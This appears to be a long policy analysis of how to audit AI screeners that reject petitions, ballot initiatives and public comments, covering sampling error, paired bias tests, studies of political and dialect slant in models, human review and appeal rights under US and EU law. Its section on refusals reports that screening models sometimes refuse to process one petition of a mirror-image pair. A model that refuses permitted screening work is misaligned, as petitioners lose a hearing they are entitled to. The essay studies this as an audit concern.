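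An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample of 300 rejections can say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all rejections were wrong, such a sample would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the UK, an error rate of 1% would mean about 137 wrongly rejected petitions. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without an error.

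Readers also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when real errors are rare. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of correct rejections would report about six errors in a sample of 300 correct rejections. The second and third readings should remove most of these false alarms.

Re-reading a sample works less well for public comments, because even a sample of 300 would probably miss a point made by one person in a thousand.

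### Re-running past decisions

An office can test a model on old petitions before using it on new ones. UK Parliament's downloadable data suits this well. Each record has the petition's text and result, the times when it gained its five supporters and when it opened, and a field for the reason if staff rejected it.

An auditor can test a screener on petitions that staff have already decided. The auditor first fixes the model version, the instructions and the cut-offs. The test should use decisions made after the model's training data ends, since that data may include earlier petitions and their results. To test whether the model can identify duplicates, the auditor also has to reconstruct which petitions were open on the day of each decision. The model then screens the petitions, and people judge the cases where its answer differs from the staff's, without knowing which answer is the model's.

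The UK data has a flaw that could make a model look much better than it is. Staff redrafted about 90% of the petitions they opened, and the data contains only one version of each petition, so most of the admitted ones appear in edited form while the rejected ones probably don't. A model could match many of the staff's decisions just by recognising tidy prose. A fair test would need the original drafts.

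An auditor can use the same data to check whether petitions on some subjects wait longer than others, without making any judgement about the rules. A petition to repeal the Online Safety Act took 32 days to open after its fifth supporter signed, and "Call a General Election" took 20. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but an auditor could compare thousands.

### Comparing several models

Checking a screener against past staff decisions can't reveal a mistake that the staff and the model both make. A second model might reveal it, and Najera and colleagues propose directing human readers to the comments on which models disagree.

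Having people review the petitions on which two models disagree works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 50 of the same 1,000 valid petitions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only two or three petitions. Reviewers would read about 95 petitions and find nearly all of the first model's errors. If the models share half their errors, reviewers would read only 50 petitions and find half of the first model's errors. An office whose models share errors would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that its models were better.

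Models from different companies are better than two versions of the same one, but their errors may still not be independent. The auditor therefore also needs to check some of the cases where the models agree.

### Admitting some rejected proposals at random

None of these methods shows what would have happened to a rejected proposal. To find that out, an office has to accept some. For example, UK staff could open for signatures a random 1% of the petitions they would otherwise reject, leaving out any that might be defamatory or break a court order. That would have added about 137 petitions in the current Parliament.

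About 5% of the petitions that opened in 2025 reached 10,000 signatures. If rejected petitions were just as popular, about seven of the 137 would get that far. If none did, the office could be fairly sure that the petitions it rejects are less likely to reach 10,000 signatures than the ones it opens.

A popular petition can still break the rules, so signatures don't show whether a rejection was correct. The office can use them, however, to measure how much public support a rule excludes. For example, if it let people sign a supposed duplicate, it could see whether the new petition took signatures from the existing one or attracted different people.

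Petitioners might resent depending on a lottery, and some would resubmit until they were drawn. The office could reduce resubmissions by entering each request only once. Ballot initiatives are harder because a title board can't waive a constitutional rule for research. It could instead give a full hearing to a random sample of the measures a model recommended rejecting.

Random admission is easiest with public comments. An agency could pick 500 comments at random from those a model had labelled "not substantive" and mix them, unmarked, with the ones officials read closely. If officials decided that two of the 500 needed an answer, the agency could estimate that it was missing roughly 400 such comments for every 100,000 the model set aside. An estimate based on two comments would be very rough, but it would justify taking a larger sample.

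### Is the screener harder on some people than on others?

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 5% of valid petitions by native English speakers and 8% of those by people writing in a second language. Auditors usually want at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of valid petitions they need from each group is roughly

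n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The first bracket contains the standard values for those two requirements. The rest of the formula compares the random variation in the two error rates with the size of the gap. The table assumes that about a quarter of submissions are valid, as in the UK.

| False-rejection rates to tell apart | Valid petitions needed per group | Total submissions per group |
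|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 | about 32,600 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 | about 4,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | about 1,700 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | about 550 |

UK staff opened only 4,530 petitions in almost two years, so few minority groups will have sent enough valid petitions for an auditor to detect anything but a very large gap. The office would also have to know who belonged to which group.

A paired test avoids both problems, because the auditor writes the petitions. Each pair makes the same request in two ways, so differences between requests cancel out. If 4% of the pairs fail only in the second-language version and 1% fail only in the other, the gap is again three percentage points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it.

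To test for political bias, the auditor writes pairs of petitions that ask for opposite changes, such as "Lower the voting age to 16" and "Raise the voting age to 21". Both should be equally admissible, equally clear and similar in length. The list of open petitions must also be balanced between the two sides. If someone has already petitioned to lower the voting age, a screener would be right to reject only the petition to lower it, as a duplicate.

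Suppose an auditor runs 500 such pairs and 30 get different results, with the conservative version failing in 20 of them and the liberal version in 10. An unbiased screener would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of bias. It would produce a split of 22 to 8 or worse less than 2% of the time. An equal split would still be a problem for individual petitioners, because 6% of the pairs would have had different results for no good reason.

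The screener may also process one petition in a pair and refuse the other. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, found that such refusals explained a substantial part of the disparity for two models. A petition that the screener refuses to process could go unread, so an audit should count refusals as a separate result.

Auditors should also write down their comparisons in advance. Someone who makes 20 unrelated comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent bias in a fair screener.

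### Political slant in current models

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study of the 2026 US midterm elections. Researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, so the results didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection matters less here, because a public office would probably build its screener on the same interface. The bigger problem is the forced choice, because a model that leans only slightly towards one party could still name it nearly every time. The test also asked the model whom to vote for, which nobody would ask a screener.

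Tests based on longer pieces of writing have found less slant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The sixth, Grok, deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

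Some developers run their own paired tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded whether both sides had received equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The refusal rate on political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

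Anthropic wrote the test, and its model was partly grading itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with that grader 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, which is reassuring. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful but didn't engage with the request. An audit of a screener mostly avoids this problem, because the screener's decisions are "admitted" or "rejected" and don't need grading.

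Grok 4's score of 96% fits poorly with the other two results for Grok. Different versions and tasks probably explain some of the difference, but an office should be wary of relying on any single score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight smaller models on a standard political questionnaire in 14 languages. Most scored as left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the results depended heavily on the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format. When the researchers gave models political roles, the effects on other tasks varied and could not be predicted from the questionnaire results.

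OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) suggests that auditors should look hardest at emotionally charged text. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and others mildly slanted or emotionally charged toward either side. Its models stayed close to objective on the calmer questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Many petitions are angry, so mirror-image tests should include angry pairs. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT politically slanted questions, while petitions are political far more often.

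Personalisation is a smaller risk, and an office can easily remove it by running its screener without memory of earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 US users asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. An auditor could copy this design, since asking twice with memory off showed how much the answers varied even without it.

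None of these tests required a model to apply an admissibility rule, so they can't show how often a screener would treat mirror-image petitions differently. Detecting hate speech is a closer task, since offensive text is one of the UK's grounds for rejecting petitions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models with left- and right-leaning personas. One small model consistently flagged more content with a left-leaning persona, whichever political group the content attacked. No office should give its screener such a persona, but the experiment shows that a political leaning in the instructions can change how a model labels text.

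### Dialect, polish and confidence

People who know a problem best don't always write the way officials expect. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) warns that institutions may disregard responses that break their conventions. A screener could make the same mistake even without any information about the writer.

The test most like petition screening used consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite each of 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles. The styles suggested writers of different ages, education levels, social status and home areas, but the facts were supposed to stay the same. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money.

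Styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but the share awarded money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Decisions on individual complaints were much less stable. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. With GPT-5-mini, 23% of the complaints won money in some styles and not in others. An audit that looked only at average gaps would have missed most of this variation, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

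Priest also checked that the test was sound. Adding or removing facts that mattered changed the decisions at least 49 times as much as the largest style gap did, so the systems were responding to the content. Two other models checked the rewrites for accidental changes to important facts. One flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, but the decisions remained unstable among rewrites that neither flagged. Petition tests need the same check on their rewrites, since changing "ban" to "limit" would change the request being tested.

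An office could try to reduce these gaps by having a model rewrite every submission in one standard style before screening it, but it would have to repeat the audit afterwards. Rewriting cut one system's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system. Priest could not show that it made individual decisions more stable.

These results probably transfer to screening better than the political tests do, because the systems were choosing an outcome for a member of the public. But choosing the right remedy for a complaint takes more discretion than deciding whether a petition concerns a local road. Two of the three systems were also small, older models, so a current one may be more consistent.

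A confident tone may matter more than perfect English. For *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues rewrote 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and had six models review them. Versions with vocabulary and phrasing typical of native or non-native writers received similar scores, with no statistically significant differences. But each model scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as it scored the hesitant version higher. For 21% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hesitant one, and for 3% it would have done the reverse.

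The hesitant versions had almost 14 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with fewer than two in the originals. A reviewer could reasonably read some of these hedges as weakening the claims. The finding still matters for labelling comments as substantive, because a nurse who writes that a formula "may not fully reflect" night shifts has made the same objection as one who writes that it ignores them, and the agency should answer both.

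The non-native versions contained no grammatical mistakes, so that experiment is weak evidence of how models treat broken English. Other evidence is mixed. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), all six models rated learners' emails lower than versions rewritten by native speakers, as did Japanese readers. But *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that spelling mistakes had little effect on an AI system's scoring of written tests until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies had found a large effect on human raters. If that carries over to petitions, a model could be fairer than staff to people who spell badly.

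Dialect bias is harder to see. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared housing-related judgements about writers of standard American English, African American English, Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They examined the models' internal probabilities, not just the output text, and found biases linked to both race and prestige. An auditor should therefore record the screener's scores as well as its labels. If dialect lowers a petition's score from 0.96 to 0.91, its label stays the same, but the petition may fall below a cut-off.

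Dialect bias can also grow when a model sees two texts together, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which studied the character traits that models associated with tweets. Ranking comments and checking for duplicates both involve comparing texts, so an audit should test those tasks separately. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which is relevant to bodies that accept several languages, reports that models scored identical content 0.4 to 0.5 points differently on a five-point scale depending on the language.

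An office can remove some bias by hiding names and letterheads from the model. In an experiment described in *Prestige over merit* (2025), models rated economics papers higher when the papers carried the names of leading male authors and elite institutions than when they were anonymous. The paper also cites evidence that telling a model to be fair often produces only superficial improvements.

### What an outside auditor needs

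Some governments publish registers of the AI tools they use. The UK's transparency records follow a standard form, and DSIT's record for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, is fairly detailed. It names the model, describes each step, summarises an accuracy test and lists risks such as bias. The table compares the record with what an outsider would need to audit a screener.

| Material | Why an auditor needs it | In the Consult record? |
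|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | To test the model that made the decisions | Only the model's name and the version of the interface |
| Instructions and cut-offs | To see which rule the model applied | No, but the underlying software is public |
| Texts as people submitted them | To judge the decisions again | No |
| Label, score and final decision for each text | To find errors and see how often staff overruled the model | No |
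| A way to submit test cases | To run paired tests | No, though outsiders could run the public software themselves |

This is reasonable for a tool that only sorts responses for officials to check. DSIT holds that Consult makes no decisions and so needs no appeals process. An entry like this would be only a starting point for a screener that could stop a petition.

Registers also go out of date. DSIT published the Consult record in May 2025, when only a few people were testing the tool, and departments have since used it on live consultations. An office would need to add a new entry whenever it changed the model or its instructions, and keep the old entries so that an auditor could match each decision to the version of the system that made it.

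The UK already publishes the text of most rejected petitions, so anyone can re-read them. Adding the model's label and score to each one would take little extra work. The office could also let auditors run paired tests on a copy of the live system that has no effect on real petitions.

### The privacy objection

Publishing all of a screener's records would harm some of the people an audit is meant to protect. Rejected petitions and comments can contain medical details, accusations against neighbours or the names of children, and the screener may have been right to keep them off the website. A complete log would also list who had tried to petition and about what, including people whose petitions were never published, and a hostile government or a hacker could misuse it.

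Removing names helps hide who wrote a text but may not be enough. The UK Parliament's downloadable data leaves the creator's name blank in the records of its biggest closed petitions. But neighbours could probably still identify someone who wrote about a rare illness and a particular street.

The office that runs the screener could publish totals and the texts that are safe to release, and let approved auditors read the rest on its own computers under a duty of confidentiality. It should delete the sensitive material after a fixed period, long enough to cover any appeal and at least one audit. The public would have to trust the auditors, so the office shouldn't choose them.

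Privacy is another reason to use paired tests. To compare real rejection rates by ethnicity or disability, an office would have to ask petitioners for information it does not otherwise need. An auditor who invents the petitioners can test for many of the same biases without collecting data about real people.

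## How can a rejected proposer contest the decision?

An audit may show that a screener wrongly rejects 2% of petitions, but a petitioner in that 2% needs her own rejection reversed while it still matters. Contestability is a rejected proposer's practical ability to learn the reason for a decision, answer it and have the decision changed in time. Reversing a mistake in time is harder than giving reasons, particularly for ballot initiatives.

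### What a proposer needs

Citron's *Technological Due Process* starts from long-standing legal requirements: notice of a decision, an opportunity to be heard and a clear statement of reasons. The table applies them to a petition on hospital staffing that a model has labelled a duplicate.

| What the petitioner needs | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The petition never appears on the site | An email on the day of the decision, saying that a model was involved |
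| A specific reason | "Does not meet our standards" | "Asks for the same action as this open petition" |
| The passage at fault | None | The matching sentences from both petitions, side by side |
| A chance to correct it | "Start a new petition" | An edit that keeps the five supporters and the place in the queue |
| Review | The same model runs again | A different official who has the power to open the petition |
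| An answer in time | "As soon as possible" | A decision within seven days, or the petition opens |

Citron also warns that programmers routinely alter a policy when they translate it into code. A petitioner may therefore need to challenge the model's instructions as well as its answer, for example if the instructions define a duplicate more broadly than the published rule does.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's distinction between rules that fix the details of an appeal in advance, such as its deadlines, and standards that only give people a right to contest. Sponsors of ballot initiatives need fixed deadlines, because an official who can choose how long to take can delay an appeal until it is too late to get on the ballot. The paper adds that the burden of proof should fall on whoever operates the AI system. A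 petitions office would then have to show that a ground for rejection applies.

A rejected proposer needs a way to challenge the decision as well as advice on how to get a different result. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, but that advice assumes the lender was right to reject her. Similarly, if the office tells a petitioner to delete a request, she may think the rules allow that request. She should be able to delete it, open the petition now, and still appeal to have the request restored.

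### A correct reversal that comes too late

Suppose the sponsors of an initiative must hand in 120,000 signatures by 3 August and can collect 1,500 a day. They need 80 days, so they have to start by 15 May. The table compares a slow and a fast appeal of the same wrongful rejection.

| Step | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors file the initiative | 2 March | 2 March |
| Screener rejects it | 16 March | 16 March |
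| Sponsors learn the specific reason | 30 March | 16 March |
| A second official upholds the rejection | 20 April | 23 March |
| Sponsors go to court | 27 April | 30 March |
| Court reverses the rejection | 8 June | 29 April |
| Days left to collect signatures | 56 | 96 |
| Signatures they can collect | 84,000 | 144,000 |

In the slow process, the sponsors win in court but still fall 36,000 signatures short. Telling them the reason for the rejection immediately would have saved two weeks, but even with 70 days they could have collected only 105,000 signatures, which is too few. To collect enough, they would also have needed a faster review and a faster court case.

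Something similar happened in Missouri in 2019. Opponents of a new abortion law had until 28 August to collect more than 100,000 signatures for a referendum. The secretary of state refused their petition, and a court overruled him. State law still barred them from collecting signatures until he approved the ballot title, which he did with two weeks left. The Missouri Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2022, and Boldt quotes its warning that the legislature must not use "procedural formalities" to impede the right to a referendum. The ruling helped future campaigns, but it came more than two years after this campaign's deadline.

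Extending the deadline often won't work. In the slow process, 84 days pass between the rejection and the reversal, and adding them back would move the deadline to 26 October, when many voters already have their ballots. A state could instead let sponsors collect signatures under a provisional title during the appeal, at their own risk. If the court reversed a single-subject rejection, the measure would have the same text that people had signed. The state could also carry the signatures over to the next election, although that may be two years away.

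A commenter on a federal rule can contest the decision until the agency finishes the rule, but usually doesn't know there is anything to contest. The agency could email each commenter the label it assigned and allow two weeks for a reply. The nurse would then learn that her comment counted as "general support for higher staffing" and could point to her sentences about night shifts. If 1% of 100,000 commenters replied and each reply took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 83 hours.

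### People who do not appeal

Many people with a good case won't appeal. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) spoke to 44 people, including applicants, officials, lawyers and case managers, about land deeds near Chennai, India, and housing assistance around Boston. None of the decisions involved algorithms, but the barriers to appealing would probably be similar if they had.

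Boston applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority. One woman won her appeal with a case manager's help but still didn't know why the authority had turned her down. She had been reluctant to appeal because, as an immigrant, she did not want to "stir up trouble". Some applicants in India feared retaliation from local officials. The head of one US housing authority said that some appeals were held only so staff could explain what an application needed, which a better notice could have done.

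Having a petition rejected is much less serious than losing a home, so fear may matter less here and indifference more. The interviews also can't show how common each barrier is, but they suggest that a clear explanation won't be enough for everyone. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface designed to help social counselors understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system. A petitions office could give the same kind of help to MPs' staff, who already hear from constituents about rejected petitions.

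Serious defects in a case can go unaddressed when the losing side stays silent, as debt cases in Los Angeles show. Only 6% of defendants there respond, and the court usually gives the creditor a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 92 requests for such judgments and found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the six on those grounds.

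A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a screener makes few mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking whether people can use the appeal process, how long it takes, how often it changes the result and whether a different person really re-examines the case.

### Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Policymakers have mostly not taken that advice. Spatola writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With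 Humans in the Loop* (2026) that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US government.

Recent experiments partly support Green. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules they had been given.

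A screener will often make mistakes of that last kind, such as treating a call for a referendum on public ownership as a duplicate of a call for public ownership. The participants were online workers, and each figure is based on only a few tables, so trained petitions staff may do much better.

In the same experiment, half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they corrected fewer of the AI's errors as a result. They also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An office that asks for a written justification to reverse a rejection, but only a click to uphold it, will probably get fewer reversals, so it should ask for the same amount of writing either way. Paying a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

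Experts doing their normal work seem to defer less to models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) draws on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and nobody had told them to treat the score as a decision. A clerk who gets only one paragraph and the label "inadmissible" has less other evidence to weigh against the model's output.

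*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that people moved their estimates towards an AI's prediction whether or not the AI was accurate, and did so more under time pressure. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

People who often agree with a model aren't necessarily deferring to it, though. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. Many of them may have made the same decisions without it, and Lee and colleagues cite a trial in which giving judges that tool had little overall effect.

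### Should the reviewer see the model's verdict?

The closest test of this is the Los Angeles study, in which 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt cases. All of them saw the case file, and one group also saw an AI assistant's verdict on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They sometimes accepted bad advice on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

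That is good evidence for showing a model's verdict in a first review. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so following it usually helped. Using the assistant also saved students from searching about 55 pages per case, whereas a petition is only a few sentences long.

People are more likely to appeal when the model is wrong, so a model might be right about 98% of its rejections and still be wrong about a large share of those that people contest. In *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a small study of appeals in online commerce, reviewers overturned 19 of 27 decisions.

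Suppose 100 petitioners appeal and 30 of them are right. The figures in the table are invented, but they show how much harm a reviewer's deference could do.

| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections reversed | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Correct rejections reversed | 3 of 70 | 9 of 70 |
| Total mistakes | 15 | 15 |
| Loss if a false rejection is nine times as bad | 111 | 63 |

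Both methods are 85% accurate, but hiding the verdict leaves half as many valid petitions rejected. Nobody has measured these rates for petitions, so an office would have to run the experiment itself.

Hiding the verdict is also hard, because an official who handles only appeals knows that the model rejected every petition. The office would have to mix in some admitted petitions, as an auditor would. After recording a first answer, the official could see the model's reason and the passage it relied on, and decide whether to change the answer. This would keep some of the benefit the law students got from the quotations, and the office could count how often officials changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's reason.

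### What US law provides

For ballot initiatives, the main protection is a state court that examines the measure itself. A judge deciding whether an initiative covers only one subject doesn't need to know how a model reached its answer. The proposer can therefore win without seeing the model's instructions, provided the court doesn't defer to the screener.

Sponsors could also challenge a law that gave a model the power to reject initiatives. Boldt found that the highest courts of 18 states had ruled on laws changing the initiative or referendum process, and that all of them applied a stricter test than the most lenient constitutional one. Courts in ten states ask whether the law "facilitates" the process, courts in nine ask whether it is an undue burden, and some ask both. A state could argue that a model facilitates initiatives by processing them faster. That argument would be weak if the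 model often rejected valid measures and an appeal took months. Boldt also found that courts sometimes announce a strict test but then uphold a burdensome law.

The First Amendment protects campaigning for a measure more clearly than it protects the measure's place on the ballot. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court treated circulating a petition as core political speech and struck down Colorado's ban on paying circulators. But the Constitution doesn't require a state to have initiatives, and the Court held in 1984 that the First Amendment doesn't oblige officials to listen to the public. Federal courts disagree about how far the First Amendment limits rules on which measures qualify. The judge in the Arkansas case applied strict scrutiny to a limit on a title's wording. In Ohio, sponsors of the qualified immunity amendment argued that the state violated their rights by denying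 them prompt court review of the attorney general's refusals.

Federal guidance on AI applies only to federal agencies, so it can help commenters but not the sponsors of state initiatives. Bellovin's *Contestability* quotes earlier White House guidance that required, where practicable, "timely human consideration and potential remedy" for people who wanted to appeal. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it, M-25-21, also provides for human review and appeals, but only for high-impact uses. The EPA doesn't classify its comment tools as high-impact, so a commenter whose objection those tools miss gets no appeal under the memorandum.

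### What European law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows these decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. When a national law authorises such decisions, that law must include suitable safeguards.

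The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an office might avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every rejection. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a model's label could count as the decision if staff almost always followed it. To make that argument, a petitioner would need to know how often staff overruled the model.

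It is also uncertain whether rejecting an ordinary petition affects the petitioner significantly enough to fall under Article 22. Refusing to register a European Citizens' Initiative plainly has legal effects, and a parallel rule covers the EU's institutions. Petitions often reveal political opinions, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. That restriction could be a bigger obstacle to automatic rejection than the right to contest it.

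A 2025 law replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules covering decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". This wording should make it harder to avoid the rules by having a clerk approve everything without reading it.

The EU's AI Act will probably not cover most screeners. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. A screener can decide whether a referendum happens, but its purpose is to check admissibility. The category also excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly. A model that writes ballot titles is closer to the category because voters read its output, but its stated purpose would be to inform them. A court could read the category more broadly.

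Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed area counts as high-risk. For those that do, amendments adopted in July delayed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A country that wants rejected petitioners to have a reliable appeal should therefore write one into its petition rules.

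### Signers and voters lose too

When a screener wrongly rejects an initiative, people who would have signed it or voted for it lose that chance. Most of them never hear about the rejection. If only the sponsor can appeal, they depend on the sponsor, who may give up or settle for a weaker version.

A petitions office could let any of a petition's first five supporters appeal if its creator doesn't. For an initiative, a state could accept an appeal from a set number of registered voters, say 100. Publishing rejected texts would let campaign groups notice when a screener keeps rejecting petitions on their subject. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for the law to recognize several forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

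Group challenges suit AI screeners especially well, because one faulty instruction can affect many proposals. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. Suppose 137 of the UK's 13,739 rejections in the current Parliament were wrong and one in 20 of those petitioners appealed, so the office heard from about seven. If it found that a vague definition of a duplicate petition had caused one of these errors, it could recheck every rejection based on that definition, including those nobody appealed.

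Opponents need a route to appeal too, as they have in Colorado, since a wrongly admitted measure can harm the people it would affect.

### Would easy appeals bring back the backlog?

Appeals could use up the time an office saves by adopting a model, though the workload for petitions would be manageable. If one in ten of the UK's rejected petitioners had appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, staff would have spent about 458 hours on appeals over almost two years. If everyone had appealed, staff would have spent 4,580 hours, which is less than three years' work for one person.

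Successful appeals may take longer. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, overturned decisions took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest. The sample is tiny and the disputes were commercial, but an office should not base its staffing on how quickly it can dismiss weak appeals.

AI could also make appeals as easy to mass-produce as comments. Allowing one appeal per proposal would limit the volume without charging a fee. The appeal form could have fields for the ground and the sentence in dispute. Filling these in would take a few minutes and make the reviewer's job easier, though some people would need help.

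If appeals still piled up, a second model could rank them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by how strongly bias seemed to have affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. A ranking like this detects only the kind of error it is designed to measure, so it should affect only the order in which officials read appeals, and they should still read every one. For initiatives, officials should first read appeals from proposers with the fewest days left to collect signatures.
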